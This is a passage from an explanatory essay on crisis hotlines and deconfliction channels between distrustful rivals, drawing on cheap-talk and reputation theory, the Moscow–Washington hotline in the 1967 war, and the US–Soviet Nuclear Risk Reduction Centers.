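# Crisis hotlines and deconfliction channels between adversaries who distrust each other

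## What a crisis channel is, and why distrust should make it useless

A crisis channel is a line of communication that rival governments or armed forces set up in advance to keep an accident or a misreading from turning into a fight. The best known has connected Washington and Moscow since 1963. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, lists more than a dozen others, including lines between India and Pakistan, North and South Korea, and Greece and Turkey. Officials at each end usually have good reason to doubt the other side's word, but they often act on what they hear.

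Syria in April 2017 is a clear example. After American cruise missiles struck a Syrian air base, Russia, Syria's ally, announced that it was suspending the agreement under which Russian and American officers warned each other about flights over the country. The first teleconference scheduled after the strike went ahead, although the Washington Times (2017) places it before Moscow's decision. After the announcement, American officials still told reporters that the Russians "are answering on the other end" (Military Times, *Russian move halting communications could put U.S. forces at risk*, 2017). A few days later, President Vladimir Putin said on television that trust, especially between the two militaries, had most likely worsened (Los Angeles Times, 2017). In *Collision Avoidance*, which draws on interviews with current and former US officials, Weiss and Ng (2019) found that Moscow announced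 a suspension several times but never shut down the line.

Two governments on very bad terms kept exchanging messages about where their aircraft would be, even after one of them had publicly walked out. There is a simple and fairly good argument that such messages should have been worthless.

### What the channels do

Some crisis channels exist to carry urgent messages. If a missile strays or a patrol crosses a border by mistake, one government may want to explain itself to the other within minutes. Miller adds that the two sides may also need the line after fighting begins, because they can keep a war limited only if each knows what limits the other is observing, and can end it only if they can talk.

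Other arrangements give routine notice, outside any crisis, of a missile test, an exercise or a flight. Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the United States and Russia send these notices through special centres, separate from the line between heads of government. Deconfliction is a form of routine notice in which one side tells an adversary where and when its forces will act, so that the two do not collide or fire on each other by mistake. It falls well short of cooperation. American officials in Syria insisted that they did not coordinate operations with the Russians, and Weiss and Ng describe them as sharing just enough information to keep Russian personnel out of danger.

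An agreement can also set rules of behaviour and give each side a way to complain when the other breaks them. The rules may fix distances, signals or radio frequencies. The sides may complain at an annual meeting of admirals or in the next telephone call. In May 2017 a Russian fighter harassed an American refuelling aircraft near Syria. US officers raised it with the Russians, who acknowledged the problem, according to Gulf News' *US-Russia hotline is buzzing even after Syria strike*.

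One agreement often does all of this at once. The Syrian memorandum contained air-safety rules and agreed frequencies, and it set up a line that officers staffed around the clock. This mixture matters for credibility because notices and complaints produce traffic on quiet days, from which each side can learn how reliable the other's messages are. A line that officials open only in an emergency gives them no such record. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) goes further, arguing that habitual use generates trust. That may be too strong, since officers can come to rely on one kind of message without trusting the sender in anything else.

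It also matters who is talking. A hotline is a crisis channel between leaders or headquarters that both sides keep ready at all times (journalists use the word more loosely, for almost any military telephone). A line between leaders connects people who can commit a whole country. It also bypasses the ordinary workings of government, and Miller warns that it can leave most officials and officers unaware of what the leaders are telling each other. A line between headquarters connects general staffs, defence ministries or regional commands. During the war in Syria, for example, an American air operations centre in Qatar could ring the Russian air base at Khmeimim. Below that, ships and aircraft can speak directly to each other by radio. A bomber's pilot knows exactly what the aircraft is doing, which a president may not, but can make promises only about that flight.

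A narrow channel is one that the parties limit to a few kinds of message on one subject, such as the position of aircraft. A protected channel is one that both sides, by rule or habit, keep running and keep separate from their other quarrels. A narrow channel that isn't protected may close at the first serious quarrel.

Law can protect a crisis channel. Congress has forbidden military cooperation with Russia in every defence authorization act since the one for 2015, but it made clear in the act for 2019 that the ban did not cover dialogue meant to reduce the risk of conflict. Habit can also protect a channel. When the Obama administration briefly broke off talks with Russia about a Syrian peace process, the two militaries kept their own line going, as VOA reported in *US Officials*. Both militaries also agreed to keep the substance of their senior officers' conversations private. Weiss and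 Ng regard that as crucial, understandably, since an officer who expects a call to be reported in the press will speak with the public in mind.

### Cheap talk

The argument that distrust should make a crisis channel useless comes from economics. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that bind nobody and that a sender loses nothing by sending, so a liar can send them as easily as an honest sender. Farrell and Rabin (1996) add in *Cheap Talk* that the listener cannot verify these messages.

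Suppose a radar operator sees a foreign bomber heading for the coast, and the pilot radios, "This is an exercise." The pilot wants the operator to believe this if it is true, and even more if the bomber is attacking, because every minute of hesitation helps the attack. Since the pilot would send the same message either way, the operator learns nothing from it and sensibly goes by the radar. Once pilots on real exercises discover that nobody listens, they have no reason to be careful about what they say.

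Game theorists call this state babbling. Receivers ignore messages because they carry no information, and senders have no reason to make them true because receivers ignore them, so the state is hard to leave. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* state that babbling is a possible outcome in any cheap-talk game, and the only possible one when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. The bomber pilot is such a sender, because the pilot always wants the operator to hold fire.

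A listener can reasonably believe an enemy, however, if the same two air forces are flying separate missions through the same cloud and the pilot radios an altitude. As before, sending the message has no direct consequences for the pilot and binds nobody, but a false altitude may cause a collision that kills the liar too. Farrell and Rabin argue, against economists who dismiss talk altogether, that even when sending a message has no direct consequences for the speaker, the listener's response can do the speaker great harm. If a misled listener would make a mistake that hurts both, the speaker has a selfish reason to be truthful.

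These examples suggest that a listener should ask whether the speaker would want to be believed if the statement were true, and whether the speaker would still want to be believed if it were false. A statement passes if the answers are yes and no, so the statement about altitude passes and the one about the exercise fails. For a statement about plans, the listener should also ask whether the speaker would still want to carry out the plan once it was believed. "We will stay north of the river tonight" passes if believing it leads me to send my aircraft south, leaving the north clear for theirs. It fails if believing it leads me to leave the south undefended and they want to take the south.

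Most real cases lie somewhere between the collision and the attack. Adversaries want to avoid an accident but also want to hide things from each other. An air force may be glad to announce that it will be active in an area but not want to reveal its target. Theorists have shown that talk can still inform in such mixed situations, though it grows vaguer as interests diverge. Even when interests are shared, a receiver who has decided to ignore everything will learn nothing from an honest sender. Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language seldom do this, and instead start from what the words ordinarily mean and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. It is less certain that hostile general staffs interpret each other's messages this way.

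Another way out of babbling is to send checkable messages, which the receiver can soon compare with its own radar, satellites, logs or other evidence. Sending one may require no sacrifice, but the receiver will discover a lie, and the liar must expect its next message to carry less weight. The receiver can therefore learn from such messages even when the two sides' interests conflict, provided the sender expects to need the line again.

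Checking has limits that matter most in a crisis. Radar can confirm that a missile rose from the announced place at the announced time, but it cannot confirm at that moment that the launch was only a test, which is what the receiver most wants to know. A statement that the receiver can't verify until tomorrow helps build a record but is of little help to an operator who has four minutes.

### One reputation or several

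The argument so far treats each message separately, but a government that lies on one subject may not be believed on any other. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) builds a theory of diplomacy on this idea. States meet in dispute after dispute, and each time a false message is as easy to send as a true one. They have reason to be honest because honesty helps them be believed later. A state caught bluffing is less able to communicate in the near future and less likely to get what it wants.

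If that is right, and if a state has only one reputation, crisis channels between enemies should fail. Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, said publicly that the Russian defence minister had misled him about the aims of Russia's operation in Syria. The Russian defence ministry had also negotiated the air-safety agreement. An American who concluded that the ministry lies should presumably have ignored its flight notices.

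Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, explain why that conclusion need not follow. They imagine someone who hires a teenager, supposedly an expert, to build a website and finds that he is hopeless at it. If the boy's family has just moved in, the employer may decide that he is untrustworthy and drop a plan to let him look after the house over the winter. If the employer has known him since childhood and he has always done his jobs faithfully, the employer concludes only that he knows less about programming than he thinks, and still trusts him with the house.

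On this view, a state has several reputations. When it breaks an agreement, its partners have reason to lower their expectations only for other agreements that the same sort of pressure makes hard to keep and that the state values no more than the one it broke. Downs and Jones point out that the older picture, in which each state has a single reputation, fits the record badly, because the same state often keeps some treaties much more reliably than others.

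On this account, a ministry's lies about its war aims should be weak evidence that its flight notices are false, because the temptations differ. It gains something by lying about its aims and risks little, while a false flight notice puts its own pilots in danger. Lies about who bombed a hospital, however, should make officers doubt the same ministry's other answers about bombing. Downs and Jones make an exception for new states and for regimes that seem to break sharply with the past. These have no separate records on different subjects yet, so a single failure can affect how others judge them on every subject.

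The statistical evidence is indirect. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) examined militarized disputes between states from 1816 to 2001 and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face a new challenge. In the year after yielding, a country was more than twice as likely to be challenged as one that had not yielded for a decade. A country that had just yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over something else had a far smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Reputations therefore carry over from one dispute to the next, but much more weakly when the subject changes. These findings concern a reputation for resolve, meaning willingness to risk war. A reputation for honesty may behave differently, and the data don't show whether an officer would believe a flight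 notice.

### Four tests of a working channel

We therefore use the cases to ask why some narrow channels between distrustful adversaries have stayed believable when others have not. The question is practical again because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for incidents involving AI. That channel would connect people who talk about AI. A channel in which AI systems with different owners exchange messages, without a person relaying each one, may need different conditions.

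Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, an investigation for philanthropists, found a clear theory of how hotlines should help but little empirical evidence that they do. Past experience is hard to learn from, partly because people mean quite different things when they say a channel "worked".

They may mean that the line works technically, in that a message arrives unaltered and comes from the person who appears to have sent it. Washington and Moscow have tested theirs every day. These tests can't show how the equipment would perform in the conditions that would matter most, and Founders Pledge doubts that existing hotlines would survive a nuclear war, an electromagnetic pulse or a serious cyberattack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* adds the risk of spoofing, in which an outsider sends a message in someone else's name.

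A working hotline is useless if one side won't answer. North and South Korea have 33 telephone lines through the border village of Panmunjom, five of them for daily communication. In February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run factory park, the North stopped answering, and it did not resume until January 2018. Better cables would not have helped, because the obstacle was a political decision.

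The person who answers may believe the message, take it as a lie, or dismiss it as noise. More belief can also help a sender who wants to deceive, because deception needs a channel that the other side trusts. Miller points out that a malign government could use a hotline to spread false information and prepare a surprise. Ideally, the receiver believes the true messages and doubts the false ones, but a high rate of belief does not by itself show that the receiver can tell them apart.

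The last test is whether the message changes what the receiver does. Weiss and Ng describe several occasions in Syria when American officers reached the Russians but the attack they were calling about went ahead. A receiver who believes the message may not control the forces in question, or may want the attack to continue. A message can also have an effect without being believed, if the receiver hears a threat in it. The effect may be a bad one, since a hotline can carry an ultimatum as easily as a reassurance. This test is the hardest to apply from outside, because an officer who never meant to fire leaves the same record as one whom the call persuaded not to, unless other evidence shows what the officer intended before the call.

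## The Moscow–Washington hotline

The Moscow–Washington hotline is the oldest of the hotlines and one of the least restricted. When the two governments set it up in 1963, they agreed who would use it and roughly when, but put no limit on what a leader could say. Historians have to judge it mainly by one week in June 1967, because they can readily consult only that week's messages, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). During the Six-Day War that week, the leaders used the line to reassure, complain, bargain and threaten war.

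### Origins

*The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on the specialist site Electrospaces, traces the idea of a direct link between the American president and the Soviet premier to a public Soviet suggestion in 1954. In 1958 Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, proposed such a link to officials in Washington. In 1960 Gorkin printed an open letter to both leaders about the need for a telephone line. He also raised the idea that year with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and with John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both were interested. American generals and diplomats reportedly objected to a president talking to the Russians behind their backs.

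Schelling wanted a hotline to help stop a war as well as to prevent accidents. According to Miller, he expected that any general war would probably begin by mistake or against the wishes of both sides, and that stopping it would be harder than anything a modern country had attempted. He warned that the leaders might then have no quick way to reach each other unless someone had set one up beforehand.

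Governments took up the idea slowly. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, recommended proposing a telephone link at the June 1961 Vienna summit, but nobody raised it there. The United States made a formal proposal in April 1962, the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty in June, and the talks then stalled.

The crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba that October changed their minds. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word message in which Khrushchev first offered a settlement, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*. Miller gives no exact figure but quotes a 1973 newspaper account, according to which messages sometimes arrived many hours late. By the time the White House had drafted an answer, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess what the Soviet leadership wanted. Faster delivery alone would not have settled which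 message to believe, but Kennedy could have used a faster line to ask.

In December 1962 the United States repeated the proposal, warning in a paper that governments in a crisis can mistake an accident for an attack and respond too fast. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, to Washington's surprise, and the two sides signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June. Miller calls it their first bilateral arms control agreement. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step" that day.

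The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by FAS, provides for a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Each government is responsible for the part of the link on its own territory and must keep it working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The memorandum does not oblige leaders to reply or to tell the truth, and it leaves them to decide what counts as an emergency.

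### Text, tapes and test messages

The first hotline was a teletype link, in which an operator typed a message at one end and a machine printed it at the other. The red telephone shown in films never existed. The planners had considered a telephone but feared it would make war more likely. A leader on the telephone may lose his temper or phrase something badly, an interpreter may make a mistake, and each side feels it has to respond at once. Simon and Simon describe teletype as the cooler medium because it gives people at each end time to consider the message and the effect of their answer. A telephone line would also have been hard to secure, because in the 1960s hardly anyone could encrypt speech well enough, and governments with good methods would not have shared them with an enemy.

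Each side writes in its own language and the receiver translates, so the sender chooses the exact words and the receiver can check the translation against the original. This check mattered on 10 June 1967, when the American translation of a Soviet message contained a threat of military action. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was in the room and read the Russian himself to make sure that the word "military" was there.

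The hotline's messages travelled by a cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The backup was needed, since a bulldozer driver near Copenhagen once cut the cable and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

The encryption required little trust between the two governments. Each machine combined the message with a tape of random characters of the same length. If m is the message in binary digits, k the tape, and ⊕ the operation that gives 0 when two digits agree and 1 when they differ, the sender transmits c = m ⊕ k. The receiver has an identical tape and recovers the message by computing c ⊕ k = m. Nobody can break such a cipher if the tape is truly random and never reused, and operators destroyed each tape after use. Each government prepared the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through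 its embassy in the other capital. The machines came from a Norwegian company that sold them to the public for about $1,000, so neither side had to reveal its own secret methods.

Operators have tested the line around the clock, with Washington sending a message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour. They choose poems, short stories and other passages with no political content. The tests show that the equipment works, but they did not uncover every practical problem. When the first Soviet message arrived in June 1967, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, learned that the line ended in the Pentagon, not in the White House as he had assumed, and he had to order a hurried extension.

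The two governments have upgraded the equipment several times. Under a 1971 agreement, they added two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, which began operating in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines so that leaders could send maps and photographs, and in 1988 they switched off the teletype. Since 2008 the leaders' messages have gone by e-mail, while the operators use a chat program to coordinate. Routine missile notices go through separate Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

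### June 1967: from silence to the first message

The Six-Day War grew out of a false warning from the Soviet leadership, which told Egypt on 12 May 1967 that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into Sinai to replace United Nations peacekeepers and then closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel regarded as an act of war. For more than three weeks neither superpower used the hotline. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged letters through ordinary diplomatic channels on 27 and 28 May, and Johnson's appeal for parallel action went unanswered.

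Simon and Simon count this silence against the Soviet Union, arguing that a government working for peace would have used its fastest line. The argument has some force, but Johnson did not use the line either.

Israel attacked on 5 June. In the next six days the two leaders exchanged 19 messages. The Americans also used the line to repeat a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, which is why the State Department's *Editorial Note* counts 20. No message was longer than 500 words. The Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian and the American ones 167 in English, a gap partly due to Russian's lack of articles. Moscow opened every exchange except the one about the American ship USS *Liberty*.

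Kosygin's first message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June. The State Department's note calls it the first substantive message since the line opened, although the Arms Control Association dates the first American use to Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Both can be true if the earlier message was a formality.

According to Davis, *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thompson recalled the following year that the Soviet operators had asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. Johnson's reply then went out addressed to "Comrade Kosygin", because the American operators had asked their Soviet colleagues for the correct form of address. The published text in Johnson, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, has "Dear Mr. Kosygin". Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end and told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether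 the president was making fun of them. Dobrynin guessed what had happened, and the misunderstanding did no harm.

Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union wanted peace throughout or had engineered the crisis and was now playing for time. Simon and Simon lean towards the second view of this message from Kosygin. It expressed a general wish to end the fighting but proposed no specific Soviet step. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. It also did not address Rusk's telegram, which had reached the American embassy in Moscow only 35 minutes before Kosygin left for the hotline room. Simon and Simon conclude that the Soviet leadership had probably drafted the message before the war began.

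This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Simon and Simon acknowledge that Moscow may not have known how the war was going, in which case the vagueness would reflect confusion rather than a plan to deceive. An American reading the text that morning could not have told which it was.

### The carriers and the *Liberty*

On 6 June Johnson complained over the hotline about Soviet press reports that American forces were taking part in the war. His argument was good because Kosygin could check it. The Soviet navy was watching the American Sixth Fleet, and Johnson told Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had already made the same complaint through normal channels with little effect. This time Moscow asked its naval forces in the Mediterranean whether American aircraft had joined the attack on Egypt. They reported that the aircraft had not, and the accusation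 disappeared from the Soviet media.

This is an unusually clear case in which a message that could be checked changed what the receiver did. The message may not have changed what Kosygin believed, since he had apparently never accepted Nasser's accusation. He did not tell Johnson the result of the inquiry, so the Americans kept arguing against a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

Two days later Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The Sixth Fleet launched aircraft from its carriers to help. Anyone watching on radar would have seen American warplanes flying towards Egypt in the middle of a war, when Egypt was already accusing the United States of bombing it. Johnson sent Kosygin a message at 11:17 a.m., and it arrived seven minutes later. He explained that the ship had been hit, apparently by Israel in error,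 and that investigation was "the sole purpose of this flight of aircraft", and he asked Kosygin to inform the proper parties. Kosygin answered at 12:20 p.m. that he had passed the message to Nasser at once.

Thompson thought this a very successful use of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president that the hotline existed partly for such cases. Most later writers have agreed with Thompson, and with reason, but the message was not the whole truth. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a collection of declassified documents, includes the fleet commander's 9:39 a.m. order, which declared the attackers hostile and authorised the pilots to destroy them if necessary to protect the ship. The commander recalled the strike an hour later, so the aircraft were already under orders to return when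 Johnson's message went out.

Kosygin could not have known the pilots' orders, and an American president who was planning to bomb Egypt would also have wanted him to believe that the flight was harmless, so the message alone proved little. It was credible because Kosygin could expect his own ships to report within the hour whether a few American aircraft had attacked Egypt or turned back, which was what mattered most to Moscow. American diplomats had also telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same account, and corrected it when they learned that the attackers were Israeli.

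It is unclear whether the message prevented anything, because no document from that day shows that Soviet or Egyptian forces were about to respond to the flight. The record does show a quick answer, a warning passed on to a third country, and about an hour of cooperation between governments that were otherwise blaming each other for the war.

### The threat of 10 June

By the morning of 10 June, Israel was advancing into Syria, the Arab state that Moscow cared about most. Kosygin wrote that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take an independent decision that might bring the superpowers "into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". It would take the necessary actions, "including military". The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, gives times for the six messages that followed one another that morning:

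| Sent (Washington time) | From | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | Kosygin | Threatens military action unless Israel stops; asks for Johnson's views |
| 9:39 | Johnson | Reports Israeli assurances of a ceasefire; asks Moscow to appeal to Syria |
| 9:44 | Kosygin | Replies that the information is wrong and that Israel is advancing on Damascus |
| 10:58 | Johnson | Asks Kosygin to confirm that he has used his influence with the Syrians |
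| 11:31 | Kosygin | Confirms that Moscow has just been in touch with Damascus |
| 11:58 | Johnson | Closes in a friendlier tone |

The machines rarely caused delays. Kosygin's first message took four minutes to arrive, and Johnson had a spoken translation 13 minutes after that. The two sides spent nearly all the remaining time deciding what to say. Kosygin's second message is an odd exception. It left Moscow only five minutes after Johnson's had left Washington, which allowed very little time for the collective deliberation that Simon and Simon assume preceded most Soviet messages.

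According to Saunders in *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms remembered people in the White House Situation Room speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard at a meeting of that kind. They worried that a polite answer might look like backing down. Johnson nevertheless sent a calm reply without threats. He also approved a proposal to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow at once, so the order also served as a message that Moscow could verify.

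Kosygin did not believe Johnson's first report about the ceasefire because the Syrians were telling him something else over his own line to Damascus. Officials in the White House Situation Room also suspected that the Israelis were still advancing, and Helms was trying to find out through friendly countries that still had embassies in Syria. The two leaders kept in contact over the hotline for three hours, but the argument was settled and the tension eased when the televised proceedings of the UN Security Council showed that Israel had accepted whatever ceasefire arrangements the UN's General Odd Bull proposed.

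The chronology suggests that Kosygin's threat played only a small part in stopping Israel. Rusk had already sent Israel a most urgent request the night before, and around 3 a.m. Washington received an assurance that Israel hoped to achieve a ceasefire within hours and did not intend to go on to Damascus. Israel had also nearly finished taking the Golan Heights. Kosygin's message led the State Department to call in the Israeli ambassador and press him again, and it may have ended the fighting a little sooner. Simon and Simon write that the gamble paid off, though they give most of the credit to the Americans for staying level-headed. The movement of the fleet, which some historians have credited with making Moscow back down, probably came too late to matter.

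### A poor place to negotiate

The exchanges of 6 June illustrate Simon and Simon's main criticism of the hotline, that it is a poor channel for negotiation. That morning Johnson suggested that Moscow support an American draft Security Council resolution calling for a ceasefire and prompt withdrawal. Kosygin did not answer for eight hours. Meanwhile, in New York, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, agreed to a ceasefire with no withdrawal, which was better for Israel. The officials in the Situation Room were surprised and delighted. Thompson said later that they would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal.

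Thompson believed that Fedorenko had agreed to something that Kosygin now wanted to escape. Simon and Simon describe instructions from Gromyko that allowed Fedorenko to settle for a simple ceasefire if he could get nothing better, which makes his agreement look less like a blunder. On either account, the Soviet Union suffered because its premier could reach the American president in minutes while its foreign ministry struggled to reach Fedorenko in New York. A deputy foreign minister finally broke the usual security rules and telephoned him on an open line. Johnson already knew that Moscow accepted the resolution by the time Kosygin told him over the hotline.

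Speed can also deprive leaders of information. On 10 June Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, had instructions to find out informally how the Americans would react if Soviet forces intervened. He had lunch with Raymond Garthoff, an American official, but by then the crisis had passed. If the morning's exchange had gone badly, Moscow would have had to decide without his report. Simon and Simon add that quick talks between two leaders leave out the allies whose fate they are discussing, and conclude that governments still need a less prominent channel for the bargaining itself. Voice or video would make discussion easier, but would bring back the risk of careless words.

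At a summit two weeks after the war, Kosygin turned down Johnson's suggestion of yearly meetings, saying that Johnson could always use the hotline. This troubles Simon and Simon, because a line that leaders use for everything loses its value as a signal of emergency. This concern is less convincing than their other one. It has some merit for a line between heads of government, but rare use also leaves each side with little record from which to judge the next message.

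### After 1967

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in the Cold War in which either side used the line. It carried a message in an acute crisis on 10 June 1967, contrary to the claim that it never has. A stronger criticism is that apparently neither side used it in two dangerous moments listed in *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*. In November 1979 American warning systems falsely reported a full-scale Soviet nuclear attack, and in November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer led Soviet officials to suspect that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. Both were much closer to the accidents and misreadings for which Kennedy's officials built the line than most of the occasions on which leaders used it.

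Some later messages were meant to frighten the other side. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft one "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, as he put it. Miller remarks that the line's creators did not have this use in mind.

The documents from October 1973, when Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel, show which messages went over the hotline. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, certainly used it on 23 October. The copy of his message in Brezhnev (1973), *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, is marked "HOTLINE" and received at 12:36 p.m. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified papers, describes the message as a protest against Israeli violations of the ceasefire and the trapping of Egypt's Third Army. Nixon replied 34 minutes later.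 He said he understood that the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, but promised to insist that Israel respect it.

Brezhnev's more famous letter of 24 October, after which the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces, almost certainly did not go over the hotline. The published copy, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), comes from the file of Kissinger's dealings with Dobrynin, and the National Security Archive lists it separately from the hotline protest. The next Soviet reply also went by hand. *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1973) records that he passed it urgently through Kissinger on 25 October. The hotline then came back into use with a message from Brezhnev, which the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* places just after papers from the evening of 26 October. Soon afterwards, in *Hotline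 Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to take up the question of food, medicines and blood for the Egyptian troops across the Suez Canal.

An ambassador probably delivered the most alarming letter of that crisis, while the hotline carried complaints about a ceasefire and arrangements for medical supplies. Leaders used whichever channel suited them.

When Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to send what he later called the toughest message of his time in office. He judged Brezhnev's reply to be untruthful, but the Americans did not give up on the line, which suggests that their distrust of the Soviet government did not fully extend to the hotline. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* records further use in 1981, when a Soviet invasion of Poland seemed possible, and in 1982, after Israel invaded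 Lebanon. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed improving the equipment.

The hotline's later use shows that the line survived, but not that American officials believed the next Soviet message. Keeping a hotline costs little, and a government may want one for the day it has something to say, even if it expects to hear lies in return. The disputed reply was also about Soviet motives for invading a neighbour, which Moscow had strong reason to misrepresent and Washington could not quickly check. Carter could distrust Brezhnev completely on that subject and still have reason to listen if Brezhnev told him that a missile had gone off course.

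### The line today

Miller wrote in 2020 that the hotline had been in working order continuously since 1963. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, last revised in September 2023, a year and a half into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, still describes it in the present tense as a secure computer link for e-mail. The presidents' telephone calls use a separate connection, the Direct Voice Link, which their staffs usually book in advance so that interpreters can attend. News of a call therefore does not show that anyone has used the hotline. The hotline could also have been used without any public report, because under a 1985 American directive only the president may decide to reveal its use.

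## Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers: routine notices of missile launches

Leaders have used the hotline rarely, and mostly when something had gone wrong. On 1 April 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened a second link for routine messages. It connects their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff send each other notices about missiles and exercises. Under one treaty alone, they exchanged about 40 notices a week for 12 years.

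### The 1987 agreement

The idea came from Congress, where a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed in the early 1980s centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that the group also wanted close contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism and a continuing dialogue about doctrines and forces. The American and Soviet governments agreed to much less. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations, but CIA reports from the talks suggest that the Soviet delegation insisted on a strictly nuclear role.

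The foreign ministers signed the agreement on 15 September 1987. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, which reproduces the text with a commentary, explains that the centres exist to pass on the notices that other agreements require, and that they have no role in managing crises and do not replace the hotline. Each side may also send anything else it likes "as a display of good will". The two sides agree on the scope and format of each notice in advance, keep the messages confidential unless both decide otherwise, and meet at least once a year to review the link. Either can withdraw on 12 months' notice.

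The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Staff test the line every two hours. Each side writes in its own language, as on the hotline. American watch officers translate incoming notices and pass them to the agencies that need them. Negotiators have already settled what a notice must contain, so no minister has to decide whether to send one or how to word it. Those decisions took most of the time when the hotline was used in June 1967.

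Traffic grew quickly. The U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) dates the first American notice to five days after the centres opened and the first Soviet one to 2 June 1988. By the end of that year the centres had exchanged 1,800 messages, nearly all of them under the new treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

### What a launch notice contains

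Since 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had had to notify each other of a missile launch only if the missile would fly beyond national territory towards the other country. The agreement they signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988 requires notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. FAS's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1988) gives the full text, which is barely a page long.

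The notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warheads will land. It stays valid for four days from the planned date, and the sender need not report a delay or cancellation within that time. For a submarine launch, the sender may give the launch area as just a sea, a bay or one quarter of an ocean. The sender also decides how large to make the impact area. These allowances let a navy announce a launch without revealing where its submarine is.

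The 1988 agreement does not require the sender to give the type of missile, the number of warheads or the purpose of the launch. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes such notices as signalling that a launch is a test and not an attack. Strictly, the receiver has to infer this from the announced date and a harmless impact area.

### Checking a notice against the sky

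Both countries have early-warning satellites that detect the heat of a rising missile, and radars that can then follow its path. The country that receives a notice can therefore compare it with the launch while the missile is still in the air. It can also detect a launch that was never announced. If a government announces one missile aimed at a test range and fires 50, or fires one at a city, the other country can tell within minutes that the notice was false.

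Tracking a missile cannot reveal the sender's intentions, but this matters little for an ordinary test, because a single missile heading for an empty stretch of ocean is not much of a threat. With the notice, the receiving country can check whether the missile is going where the sender said it would, without having to judge whether the sender is peaceful.

A launch notice can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the early-warning crews. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket after notifying the Russian foreign ministry through the usual procedure. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the crews. They reported a possible attack, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre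 would have prevented the alarm. That seems likely, since the centre belongs to the same ministry as the crews, but Norway had no arrangement to send notices through it.

After that scare, the two governments also agreed, in June 2000, to open a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would exchange data from their early-warning systems around the clock. It never opened. According to Alberque and colleagues, talks stalled over missile defence, funding, liability and tax, and the two sides gave up after Russia broke the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The 1988 agreement, which requires much less, has run without a reported disruption.

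### An alert and an accusation

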